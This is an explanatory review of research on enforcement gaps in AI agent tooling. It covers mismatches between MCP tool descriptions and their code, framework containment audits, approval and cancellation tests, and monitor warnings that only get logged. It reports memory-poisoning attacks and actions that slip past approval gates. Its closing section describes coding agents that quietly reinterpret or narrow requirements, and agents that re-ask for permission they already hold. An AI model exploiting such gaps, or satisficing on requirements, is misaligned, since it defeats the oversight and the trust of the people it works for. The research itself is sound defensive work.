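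Prose2Policy accepted 389 of 485 statements as clear policies and produced code that compiled for 371 of those, or 95.3 percent. Of the compiled policies, 82.2 percent passed tests of access they should allow, and 98.9 percent passed tests of access they should refuse. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the generated code refuses everything it does not explicitly allow, and a policy that refused all access would pass every refusal test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most failures in the tests of allowed access to faulty tests for complex policies.

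Prose2Policy derives its policy code and its tests from the same extracted elements, so if the model drops the condition "during business hours" from a rule, the policy will allow access at night and the tests will still pass. For this reason, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests separately. They also warn that the same sentence can yield different code on different runs, so a company that regenerates its policies would have to review even those whose wording has not changed.

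## Tool and framework descriptions compared with source code

An agent connected to an MCP server receives each tool's name, its list of inputs and a short description written by the developer. The model chooses among the tools using only this information, without seeing any code. If a description is wrong, the model will plan around behavior the tool doesn't have, and a person who reads the same description before approving a call will be misled too. The protocol has no mechanism for checking descriptions against the code.

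*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the descriptions of 2,214 Python servers listed on MCP marketplaces with their source code.

### What counts as a mismatch

Shi and colleagues call a tool inconsistent if it does something other than what its description claims, or if it has effects on its surroundings that the description leaves out. With Φ for the tool's function and Ψ for its effects, the condition is:

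Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed)

The function in a tool's description and the function in its code have to match in both directions, but the description may mention effects that never occur. For example, a tool that never deletes files can still be consistent with a description that warns it might.

The definition yields seven types of mismatch, which the study illustrates with a file-search tool.

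| Type | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Undeclared resource use | "Search local files by name" | First builds an index of the whole disk |
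| Undeclared change of state | "Search local files by name" | First opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Undeclared data leak | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the search term to a remote server |

The bottom three rows are undeclared side effects. These sometimes overlap with the other types, since a tool that searches cloud storage without declaring it also sends the search term off the machine. Shi and colleagues count each case under one primary type, so their total is more reliable than their breakdown by type.

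### How DCIChecker works

The study's program, DCIChecker, first gathers the code behind each tool. It recognises four common ways of registering a tool in Python, finds the function the tool runs, and follows that function's calls to other functions in the same project, up to three levels deep. It leaves out routine library code and lists calls that could have side effects, such as contacting a network, reading secret settings or starting another program.

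DCIChecker then sends the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses a direct prompt to ask whether the two are consistent and a separate reverse prompt to ask whether they are inconsistent. If both answers give the same verdict and type, DCIChecker accepts that result. Otherwise, it uses a third prompt to have the model weigh the two explanations and decide.

To test the program, two of the researchers labelled 400 real tools, and a third settled their disagreements. Precision is the share of flagged tools that had a mismatch, and recall is the share of mismatches that the program flagged.

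| Prompts used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Reverse only | 78.80% | 100.00% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The same model missed more than half of the mismatches in the same code when the prompt invited it to confirm that nothing was wrong. Of the 400 tools, 153 needed the third prompt. General-purpose security scanners, which don't compare code with descriptions, found far fewer of the mismatches.

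The recall of 97.46 percent probably doesn't hold for the whole collection. The test used 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full collection it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools had a mismatch. At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 cases among the roughly 15,100 tools it passed, and its recall would be about 83 percent. Because this estimate is based on only five cases, the actual number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 870.

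DCIChecker was also weak on vague descriptions. The researchers made 40 artificial mismatches of each type, and the program detected at least 38 for every type except ambiguous functions, where it detected 26.

### Counting by tool and by server

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93 percent, but the 19,200 include 2,170 tools with no description for their code to contradict. Among the 17,030 tools with a description, the rate was 11.20 percent, or about 13 percent after correcting for false alarms and missed cases.

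The problem looks much larger when counted by server, because 775 of the 2,214 servers (35 percent) had at least one flagged tool. Someone who connected five of these servers at random would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one with a flagged tool.

The share of servers with at least one mismatch, 35 percent, is lower than expected if mismatches were spread randomly across tools. The servers average 8.7 tools each. If every tool independently had a 9.93 percent chance of a mismatch, a server with 8.7 tools would have at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9007^8.7, or about 60 percent. That would be about 1,320 servers instead of 775.

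Uneven server sizes may explain part of the difference, because for a given average number of tools, they can only lower the expected share of servers with a mismatch. If half the servers had one tool and half had 16.4, the average would still be 8.7, but only about 46 percent of servers would have a mismatch. The rest of the difference probably comes from clustering, since several mismatches on one server add only one to the count of affected servers. The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools account for 60.3 percent of all cases, while 427 servers have only one flagged tool. Mismatches within a server also tend to be of the same type, which Shi and colleagues attribute to shared templates and writing habits.

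An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), compared 10,240 servers with their README and manifest files and found substantial mismatches in about 13 percent, compared with Shi and colleagues' 35 percent. It measured the proportion of a server's functions that its documents cover and ignored claims that the code doesn't fulfil, so a server whose documents overclaimed could still get a perfect score. Shi and colleagues counted a server if even one tool's description didn't match its code, and overclaiming was the most common mismatch they found. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the problem grew.

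Both studies analyzed code without running it, and many published servers may not run at all. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to start 400 randomly chosen JavaScript servers and got a proper response from only 48.8 percent, compared with 66.7 percent of a hand-picked set. The rate for Python servers may differ, but some of the mismatches are probably in tools that nobody can use.

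### Broken safeguards and ordinary exaggeration

Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 percent of the flagged cases, or about 2.5 percent of all tools. Several real cases that Shi and colleagues describe don't fit a simple division between undeclared side effects that matter for safety and exaggerated descriptions that don't.

| Description | What the code does | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a trading order after "explicit user approval" | Submits it without asking | A stated safeguard is missing |
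| Runs database queries "safely" | Runs any command and saves the changes | A vaguely stated safeguard is missing |
| Converts a "local PDF file" to text | Uploads the file to an outside service | An expected limit is missing |
| Echoes a message | Adds a secret key to the reply | Harmful, though no stated limit is broken |
| Returns a document's text | Also saves intermediate files | Slight |
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates | None beyond a failed task |

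The trading tool is the clearest enforcement gap of the six. Its description states a safety property, but the server's code has no check to enforce it. The study lists it first as an overclaimed function, the same type as a search tool that is described as returning cloud results but doesn't. The leftover files, which are mostly a nuisance, count as an undeclared side effect. The 24.8 percent therefore includes harmless cases and may leave out some of the worst ones.

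The PDF tool is a more debatable case. "Local" could describe where the file is rather than where it is converted, which would make the description incomplete but not false. Either way, a user with a confidential file would object to its being converted elsewhere.

These cases show that such mismatches exist, but not how common broken safeguards are, because Shi and colleagues selected them as illustrations. Nobody has counted how many of the 1,907 descriptions promise a safeguard. Many errors in descriptions have little to do with safety. For example, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found wrong explanations of a tool's inputs in 3,449 of 10,831 servers.

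Li and colleagues also found mismatches that bear on safety. One server's documentation described its GitHub integration as read-only, but the code included a function that changes user information. A trading server's documentation left out the functions that place and cancel orders. A model connected to that server might still see those functions in its list of tools, and a person who had read only the documentation would not know the model had them.

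MCP servers can also declare risk more formally, by attaching annotations such as "read-only" or "destructive" to a tool. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools and found that only 3.1 percent declared a destructive operation, while 26 percent had no annotations. One publisher supplied 45 percent of the tools, but excluding it barely changed the share declared destructive. They did not examine the servers' code, so their results don't show how many destructive tools lack the label.

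The specification treats a tool without annotations as destructive, so a missing label isn't a false statement. A label protects the user only if the program running the agent responds to it by requesting approval, and few programs do.

### The Containment Gap

Frameworks are further from the finished agent than tools are, because another developer still has to build something with them. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) audited LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK against six principles for containing an agent. Two raters used documentation, source code and published security studies to judge whether each framework had a mechanism for each principle and whether that mechanism was on by default. They agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a third rater helped settle their differences.

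| Principle | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy check between the model's plan and the action | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Limits on the tools and parameters of each session | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| A check on everything written to long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Security checks at every stage, not only on input | Optional | Absent | Optional |
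| Verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Monitoring that can step in during a run | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Of the 18 ratings, none was "on by default", ten were "optional" (a developer has to configure the mechanism), and eight were "absent".

Some of the ratings are hard to interpret. The OpenAI SDK is rated "absent" for memory because, according to the audit, it has no memory layer of its own, so a framework with nothing to protect gets the same rating as one that stores unchecked text. The SDK is rated "optional" for credentials even though, according to the audit's note, it has no cryptographic verification.

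Hossain and colleagues then tested whether the missing mechanisms matter. They built a simulated benefits office on LangChain and placed one false policy note in the agent's memory. With a small language model, the agent wrongly refused 88.9 percent of eligible applicants from the targeted region. A simple check on what enters the memory blocked the note, and accuracy recovered. The researchers designed the check for this kind of note and concede that rewording the note could defeat it. They did not run these tests on the other two frameworks.

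According to the paper's subtitle, frameworks "fail public-facing safety requirements", but these requirements are the paper's own six principles, and the raters did not record what each framework's documentation promised. If LangChain's manual doesn't state that the framework checks what goes into memory, the lack of a check may be a serious weakness, but it isn't an enforcement gap. The ten "optional" ratings are even weaker evidence, because a manual that tells developers to switch on a guardrail is accurate if the guardrail works once it is on.

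The audit does support a narrower conclusion, that a developer who builds on these frameworks and changes no settings gets none of the six protections. A larger study of a single safeguard, human approval, found a similar result. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to trace how the source code of 41 open-source programs handles a model's call to an MCP tool. Sixteen of the programs were development kits, including the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain's adapters for MCP. None of the 16 requires a person's approval by default. Seven have a dedicated approval option, five have a general hook where a developer can add one, and four have neither.

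According to Yao and colleagues, these kits leave approval to application developers by design, but 16 of the 25 applications in the study have no approval step in their default setup. Under the MCP specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a program without an approval step doesn't break a binding rule.

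Documentation can still promise a safeguard that is missing because one developer relied on another to provide it. Yao and colleagues cite a server that connects agents to mapping software and normally doesn't ask users to confirm anything. Its instruction file explains why: "MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". That is false for most of the 41 programs. The description of the trading tool in Shi and colleagues' study doesn't specify which program shows the confirmation prompt, so the tool's developer may also have expected the user's application to show it.

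Yao and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server's side, with an interval of 82 to 95 percent. Tools that do request confirmation often depend on the application to relay the request to the user. Of 168 tools that request it by default before a destructive action, 38 refuse to run when the application can't relay the request. The other 130 can still run. In 100 of these, the model can supply the confirmation, and the other 30 proceed without it.

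To measure the combined effect, the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, the default setup lets the call run without a person's approval. When the researchers added seven closed-source products, which they assessed from documentation, the figure fell to 47.5 percent. Both figures weight every application equally, regardless of how many users it has, so they don't measure the share of real deletions that run without approval.

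If every application adopted the safer default of asking before running any tool that lacked a "read-only" or "non-destructive" label, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. But users would also get a prompt in 82.6 percent of pairs with a harmless tool, up from 32.5 percent. Those pairs cover only tools that the study's search program had flagged as destructive. People who see that many prompts may stop reading them, and Yao and colleagues measured only whether a prompt exists.

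### Success messages for actions that had no effect

A tool's report of what it has just done can also be inaccurate. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, sorted 407 closed bug reports from 279 projects into a taxonomy of faults. One category, "tool execution logic", covers operations that the software logs as successful although they don't have the intended effect. The causes include parameters that the code ignores, wrong assumptions about the state of another component, and updates that never reach the underlying system.

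Only 5 of the study's 419 fault labels belong to this category, compared with 29 for documentation and 11 for tool authorization, which includes tools that act outside their permitted scope. These are counts of reported and closed bugs, so they are weak evidence of how often each fault occurs. They probably understate false success messages more than most faults, because people are less likely to investigate after a success message than after a crash. Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed 41 practitioners, 53 percent of whom had encountered faults in calling or running tools, but the survey didn't separate the ten kinds of fault in that category.

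Trofimov and Novikov describe a related failure in which the tool returns no result. An agent tries to pay an invoice, the connection drops before a reply arrives, and the scaffold treats the payment as complete and closes the order. They call this a missing committed effect. A scaffold can avoid it if the payment service offers a way to check whether the payment went through, but MCP's annotations have no field for declaring such a check. A false success message is harder to guard against because nothing indicates that the result is wrong.

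The fault directly affects safety when the operation is itself a safeguard, such as revoking access or stopping a payment. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `cancel_refund`. A manager spots a mistaken refund of $640 and has the agent cancel it, but the money has already gone out. The payment service replies that it is too late, the tool ignores the reply, and the log records a successful cancellation. A reviewer could notice the ignored reply by comparing the tool's description with its code. If the payment service had instead accepted the request and done nothing, the shop's code would look correct, and someone would find the error only by checking the account.

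## Tests of approval, cancellation and timeout controls

Comparing documents with code can show that a check is missing. Whether an existing check works is hard to judge by reading, because it may depend on timing, the underlying framework, or what happens when a paused run resumes. A conformance test runs the software to see whether it satisfies a stated clause.

A tester could check the shop's approval promise in four steps:

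1. Take one clause: no refund above $200 goes out before a member of staff accepts it.
2. Write down the observation that would violate it: the payment service receives a request for more than $200 while the refund is still waiting.
3. Build the smallest program that could produce that observation. A script stands in for the model and requests a $640 refund, and a fake payment service records every call it receives.
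4. Run the program, leave the approval request unanswered, and record whether the violation occurred.

The tester defines the violation in advance so that nobody can reinterpret an awkward result afterwards. Scripting the model removes chance from the test, and the clause should hold whatever the model requests because it concerns the scaffold. One violation disproves a "never" claim, but a pass covers only the path the program took, so the shop would pass this test even though `refund_items` still pays without approval.

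Tests of controls that stop a running agent need more runs, because the stop may race with an action already under way. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) recommends pressing Stop at each phase of a turn, from before the model request to the middle of a tool call, and repeating some phases thirty times to catch races. The test should order events by sequence number, since two events can occur in the same millisecond.

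### Four clauses for stopping an agent

Sajjad Khan used this method in *Stop Means Stop* (July 2026) to test six open-source agent frameworks. The tests used no language model. Each test tool wrote one log entry at the moment its action became irreversible, such as when it handed over an email for delivery. Khan checked the frameworks against four clauses.

| Control | Clause | Source of the expectation |
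|---|---|---|
| Approval | No gated action runs between the pause and the decision | LangGraph's documentation offers to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input" |
| Rejection | A rejected action never runs | A practitioners' guide presents the pause as holding the action until a person decides |
| Resume | Each action runs at most once | "Resume" suggests that finished work stays finished |
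| Cancellation or timeout | Nothing lands after the caller has learned of the stop | The names of the controls |

All four are safety properties, so a single run is enough to violate any of them. The documentary evidence for them is uneven. Of the six frameworks, Khan quotes only LangGraph's own wording. LangGraph's documentation warns that a resumed step starts again from the beginning. Khan found no framework documentation stating that other actions continue during an approval pause.

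### Results for six frameworks

Each cell in the table tells whether Khan observed the violation. "Threaded" tools run in a separate thread, which Python can't interrupt from outside.

| Framework | Action runs during an approval pause | Finished action repeats after a resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Only with threaded tools | Yes |
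| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, with threaded tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Only with threaded tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Only with threaded tools | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes, with threaded tools | No, but the report comes late |

Five of the six frameworks let an action run during an approval pause. These five represent four independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph. The sixth, CrewAI, had no approval control that acts before a tool runs, and its human-input feature collects feedback afterwards. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

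Whether cancellation worked often depended on how the tool was written. With a threaded tool, the framework reported that the run was over, but the tool kept running and completed its action. Three of the Python frameworks stopped the same tool cleanly when Khan wrote it as asynchronous code, which hands back control at certain points. JavaScript can't interrupt the equivalent code, so in LangGraph.js the tool still completed its action. A person who clicks "cancel" can't see how the tool was written or whether it stopped.

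Joshi found a similar fault in Crewroom, a harness Joshi built. In all three trials, pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The program then exited with the code for success. Crewroom had passed a test of a narrower claim, that no new tool starts after a stop. When Joshi assessed the whole harness against a 30-item checklist, 11 items held, 14 did not, and 5 went untested. Joshi was the only rater, but people have little reason to exaggerate the failures of a harness they built.

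In the timeout tests, LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. An action that continues past that deadline is a hazard for the developer, but it isn't a gap between the framework's documentation and its code, because the framework doesn't offer that control. OpenAI's kit rejects the use of its own timeout on a synchronous tool, one that blocks until it finishes, so the developer learns of the problem before anything runs.

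CrewAI's pass is less reassuring because it waited for the overdue action to finish before reporting a timeout. No action took effect after the report, so CrewAI satisfied the clause, but a user who saw "timeout" would probably conclude that the action had not happened.

LangGraph repeats actions because it is designed to save a paused run and later restart the paused step from its first line. If the shop's code printed a courier label and then asked for approval in the same step, approving the refund would print a second label. The three frameworks without this fault keep a record of finished work. LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, so the behavior contradicts only what the word "resume" suggests.

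### An action beside the gate

The failure Khan ranks as most serious occurs when a scaffold runs two actions at once and only one reaches an approval gate. Suppose the shop's agent requests two actions in the same reply, a refund and an email to the customer. The times below are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The model requests a $640 refund and an email telling the customer that the money is coming |
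| 1 ms | The scaffold starts both actions in the same step |
| 2 ms | The refund reaches the approval gate and pauses |
| 30 ms | The email goes out |
| 31 ms | The step ends, and the scaffold asks the manager to approve the refund |
| 20 s | The manager rejects the refund |

The customer now has an email promising money that the shop has refused to pay. The manager couldn't have prevented this by responding faster, because the request for approval appeared only after the step had ended. In one of Khan's demonstrations on LangGraph, a real web request reached a local server 512 milliseconds before the rejection, a delay that came from the test script. Khan also tried five pause lengths from zero to two seconds, twenty times each, and the neighbouring action ran every time.

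To check that this wasn't limited to a few hand-written examples, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each had three to eight steps arranged as a tree, with one approval gate and one to three actions placed at random.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
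| After the gate, on its own branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph finishes the step that contains the gate and then schedules no new ones, so the fault is predictable. The bottom row shows that the fault is also limited to actions outside the gate, because LangGraph always held actions that the workflow placed behind the gate. In the shop's case, the refund that the manager rejected never goes out, but the email does. Whether that breaks a promise depends on whether the shop said that everything would wait or only the refund.

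Khan's rejection test counts a violation whenever the neighbouring action has already run. *Stop Means Stop* acknowledges that this follows directly from the pause failure and isn't a separate fault. A violation on this test doesn't show that a framework ran a gated action after a person refused it.

### How often models trigger the fault

The fault can occur only when a model requests several actions in one reply. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. Among runs in which the model made the consequential call, GPT-4o requested a lookup in the same reply in 14 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent. The rates varied sharply by task. In a clean-up task, GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs and Claude in none. In a transfer task, Claude combined them in 34 of 100 runs and GPT-4o in none.

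Three other models seemed almost immune when Khan first tested them, but this may have been an effect of the shared routing service Khan used. In a control test over that route, they never combined even two harmless lookups (0 of 90 trials, against 12 of 15 for GPT-4o). Khan also tested Llama 3.3 70B and newer Gemini and DeepSeek models through other providers. Llama combined the calls in 8 percent of usable runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent, and DeepSeek V4-flash in none of 975 runs.

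Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to trigger the fault.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Whenever a model combined the calls, the action ran during the pause. GPT-4o gave similar results on two other frameworks, with 121 of 300 runs affected on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js. When Khan sent every action through SoundGate, an external gate built to fix the problem, none ran before a decision.

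The total of 215 does not estimate how often deployed agents fail, partly because of the choice of tasks and partly because Khan's workflow put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, so the action did not depend on approval. The random workflows suggest that if the pause had been placed before the action, LangGraph would have held the action and let only the harmless lookups through. The experiment does show what happens when developers arrange their workflow as Khan did, or require approval for one of two consequential actions and forget the other.

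On tasks that Khan didn't write, the models mostly didn't trigger the fault. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools on τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The models often requested several lookups at once but usually requested consequential actions one at a time. Of 71 replies that requested a consequential action, none also requested a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such replies, and Claude never did.

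When tasks called for two independent actions, however, GPT-4o requested both together. It did so in all 500 of Khan's runs, which covered five tasks such as deploying software and notifying the team. Such tasks aren't unusual, since the benchmark's reference solutions need at least two consequential actions in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. Developers therefore can't rely on a model to request actions one at a time.

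GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and newer models may combine calls more or less often. The frameworks' results don't depend on the model, but a framework update could change them.

### Whether an implied contract is a fair standard

None of these frameworks formally guaranteed Khan's four clauses, but the clauses arguably still apply because many users know nothing about a control except its name. Khan argues that someone who requires approval before a refund means that the refund must wait, and isn't "reasoning about event-loop scheduling". LangGraph's documentation also describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests that the whole workflow pauses, not just one branch.

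Framework developers could reasonably reply that people use parallel branches so that work can continue while one branch waits, and that a tool nobody marked for approval arguably need not stop. Khan cites a LangGraph issue, filed by a maintainer, as a sign that the developers see the gap too. But the issue concerns a step with two pending approvals that runs again after one is answered, not an action that runs while another branch waits for approval.

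Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, and again saw a neighbouring action complete during an approval wait. Khan doesn't call this a mismatch, because Temporal's documentation never implies that a wait in one branch pauses the others. Temporal also documents that cancellation needs the tool's cooperation. In the tests, a tool that regularly reported back to Temporal stopped when asked, while one that didn't report back finished its work after the caller had seen the cancellation.

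The standard seems fairest where the user has a specific action in mind. Someone who rejects a refund or cancels a deployment can reasonably expect it not to happen afterwards, however the framework schedules its work. It is less fair to assume that one approval request pauses all other work. Khan's evidence about what users expect comes from documents and an issue tracker, and a survey of people who use these controls could show how many read "pause" that broadly. None of the 13 public incidents Khan collected describes an action running during an approval pause, though users may not notice when this happens.

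### Testing acceptance as well as rejection

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with "approve" and once with "reject", and checked the resulting state of the business records. They tested both responses because a scaffold that never pays refunds would pass every rejection test. They also set a limit of 10 or 18 turns for completing approved work. Without a time limit, this requirement would be a liveness property, and no finite run could show a violation.

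With three newer models (GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5), none of the 300 rejected actions happened, but 7 of the 300 approved actions were left unfinished. Sometimes a model asked for permission it already had. In one case, a model pointed out a price difference on an exchange and asked for confirmation, which the researchers distinguish from a clear omission.

Some frameworks also failed to carry out approved actions. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when approvals for two cancellations were sent together, only one cancellation was carried out, in all three tasks and with every model. When the approvals were sent separately, both were carried out. CrewAI's Flows feature, unlike the part of CrewAI that Khan tested, can wait for a person before acting. It blocked all 672 rejected actions but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved ones. It had stored the approvals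 but, after certain pauses involving parallel branches, did not schedule the approved steps. The 672 cases repeat 42 source tasks under different conditions, so the 50% failure rate mainly reflects how many conditions triggered the fault.

A lost approval is not always the safer error, because the approved action may itself be a safeguard, such as a cancellation. A manager who approves two cancellations and sees one go through may assume that both did.

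In other tests, actions that a person had ruled out did go ahead. In Agno, another framework, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. A different payment then used up the money, but the transfer still went ahead in all four cases. Agno had kept the approval but not its condition, which is a new instance of the gap between checking an action and carrying it out.

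Deng and colleagues also tested public workflows for n8n, a tool in which people connect apps and AI models by drawing a diagram. They selected 100 workflows with approval steps and could make a fair comparison in 59. In 55, "reject" blocked the action. In the other four it didn't:

- One sent the reply to a customer.
- One queued a video for production.
- One published a post on social media.
- One followed its rejection branch correctly, then recorded the item's status as "Approved".

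The first three workflows never checked which answer the person had given. All four contain an approval step, so a reviewer who checked only for that step would have passed them. The 6.8 percent rate has an interval of 2.7 to 16.2 percent. It doesn't estimate the rate among n8n workflows in general, because the researchers selected workflows whose approval paths they could interpret.

The faults all occur where the person's answer is stored in one place and the action runs in another. According to *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), most systems keep an approval outside the workflow, as a click or an audit log entry. Nothing then checks, when the action runs, that every risky path has passed through a gate.

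### Warnings that don't stop anything

In many agents, the reviewer is a model that reads the plan and warns of anything that looks dangerous. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) examines five agent designs and frameworks: Reflexion, ReAct, Tree-of-Thoughts, AutoGen and LangChain. In their default form, all five only log the warning or pass it back to the planning model, and the run continues.

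For a warning to prevent harm, the reviewer must raise it and the program must then stop. The chance of both is the product of two rates: the detection rate p_d, which is how often the reviewer flags a harmful action, and the enforcement rate p_e, which is how often a flag stops the run. Out of 100 harmful actions, different rates would give these results:

| Detection rate | Enforcement rate | Actions stopped |
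|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0% | 0 |
| 71% | 10% | 7.1 |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| 71% | 100% | 71 |
| 95% | 100% | 95 |

When only one flag in ten stops the run, raising the reviewer's detection rate from 71 to 95 percent prevents about two more harmful actions in every 100. Stopping the run on every flag prevents about 64 more, even if the detection rate stays at 71 percent.

Wang gave agents plans that contained a harmful step and changed one setting so that warnings stopped the run instead of only being logged. The reviewer's detection rate was about 71 percent. Harm occurred in 48.3 percent of runs with logging only and in 10.8 percent when warnings stopped the run. The change also stopped 4 of 250 harmless runs.

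These measurements support multiplying p_d by p_e, but not the paper's exact formula, in which the harm rate is at least 1 − p_d × p_e. That formula would put the harm rate near 100 percent when enforcement is near zero, and at 29 percent or more with full enforcement. Both measured rates are well below these limits. The formula assumes that every harmful step succeeds unless a warning stops it, but agents sometimes gave up on the task or stopped by themselves. A better estimate starts from the 48.3 percent of runs that did harm without enforcement. If warnings stop 71 percent of those, 14 percent remain, which is close to the 10.8 percent that Wang measured.

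A setting that stops the run on a warning works only if the program recognises the warning. In a larger test with 200 tasks, Grok-4.3's harm rate was still 31.7 percent with the setting on, because many of its reviews contained no verdict the program recognised, so the runs continued. Those runs would have stopped if the program, like OpenAI's Codex, had treated an unrecognised verdict as a refusal.

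The results for AutoGen and LangChain are weaker evidence about current software because Wang inspected old versions (AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16) and then ran simulations of them instead of the frameworks themselves. Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with the Agent Framework that Khan tested. Neither old version stopped on a warning by default, though a developer could write code to make it stop.

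A warning that doesn't block an action is not always an enforcement gap. Wang points out that designers introduced self-review to improve the quality of answers, not to block dangerous actions, so a framework's documentation is accurate if it describes self-review as feedback. The gap appears when someone builds on the framework and promises more than feedback. If the shop's specification said that "a second model checks every refund", the owner would expect a failed check to stop the payment. If the check only logged a warning, the shop would still pay refunds it should have refused, even when the warnings were accurate.

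## Experiments on whether coding agents implement stated requirements

An enforcement gap can begin before a coding agent writes any code. In *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied agents that think of a design that meets a requirement but choose one that doesn't. They call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough.

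### Dropping a design that met the requirement

By Wang and Zhang's definition, an agent satisfices on a requirement when three conditions hold:

1. The agent considers a design that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
2. It commits to another design it has considered, which doesn't meet the requirement.
3. It accepts this second design, because the design does meet the requirement under assumptions that the agent has added.

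The definition builds on Zave and Jackson's satisfaction argument, with the agent supplying an assumption that doesn't follow from the task description. The first condition rules out cases where the agent never considered a compliant design.

In one of Wang and Zhang's examples, the task was to make cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects, handle records in which some fields fail to convert. A user could then send corrected data, and the library had to return a new result, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields".

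The agent, which ran on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields. That would have met the requirement, but any failed field that the new data didn't cover would have lost its original error message. To keep those messages, which the task didn't require, the agent merged the whole original input with the new data, so new data could overwrite fields that were already correct. In its reasoning, the agent described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and it took "preserving" to mean only that the fields would still be in the result. The code failed two of 69 tests.

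Wang and Zhang sort the agents' reasons into four kinds. The table shows how many times two models reported each kind on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks.

| Kind of reason | What the agent concludes | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers will never arise | 22 | 95 |
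| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict | It conflicts with another requirement and can give way | 13 | 23 |
| Total | | 90 | 227 |

An agent building the shop's `refund_items` tool could leave out the approval gate because it assumes that a partial refund will never exceed $200.

GPT-5.6-Luna reported at least one such choice in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. These figures don't show how many requirements the agents broke. Wang and Zhang collected the reports before the agents wrote any code, included cases where an agent was still undecided, and didn't check each reported choice against the final program. An agent asked to list its departures from a task may also invent some in response. But the researchers asked only once per task, so the counts leave out any choices the agents made later.

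The way they asked mattered. Their method, Satisfix, interrupts the agent just before it starts to write code. Satisfix sends a message, written as if from the task's maintainers, saying that they may revise the description and asking where the agent concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. A second message says that the maintainers didn't send the first and that the task hasn't changed. The agent must then check each choice it reported against the description before it continues.

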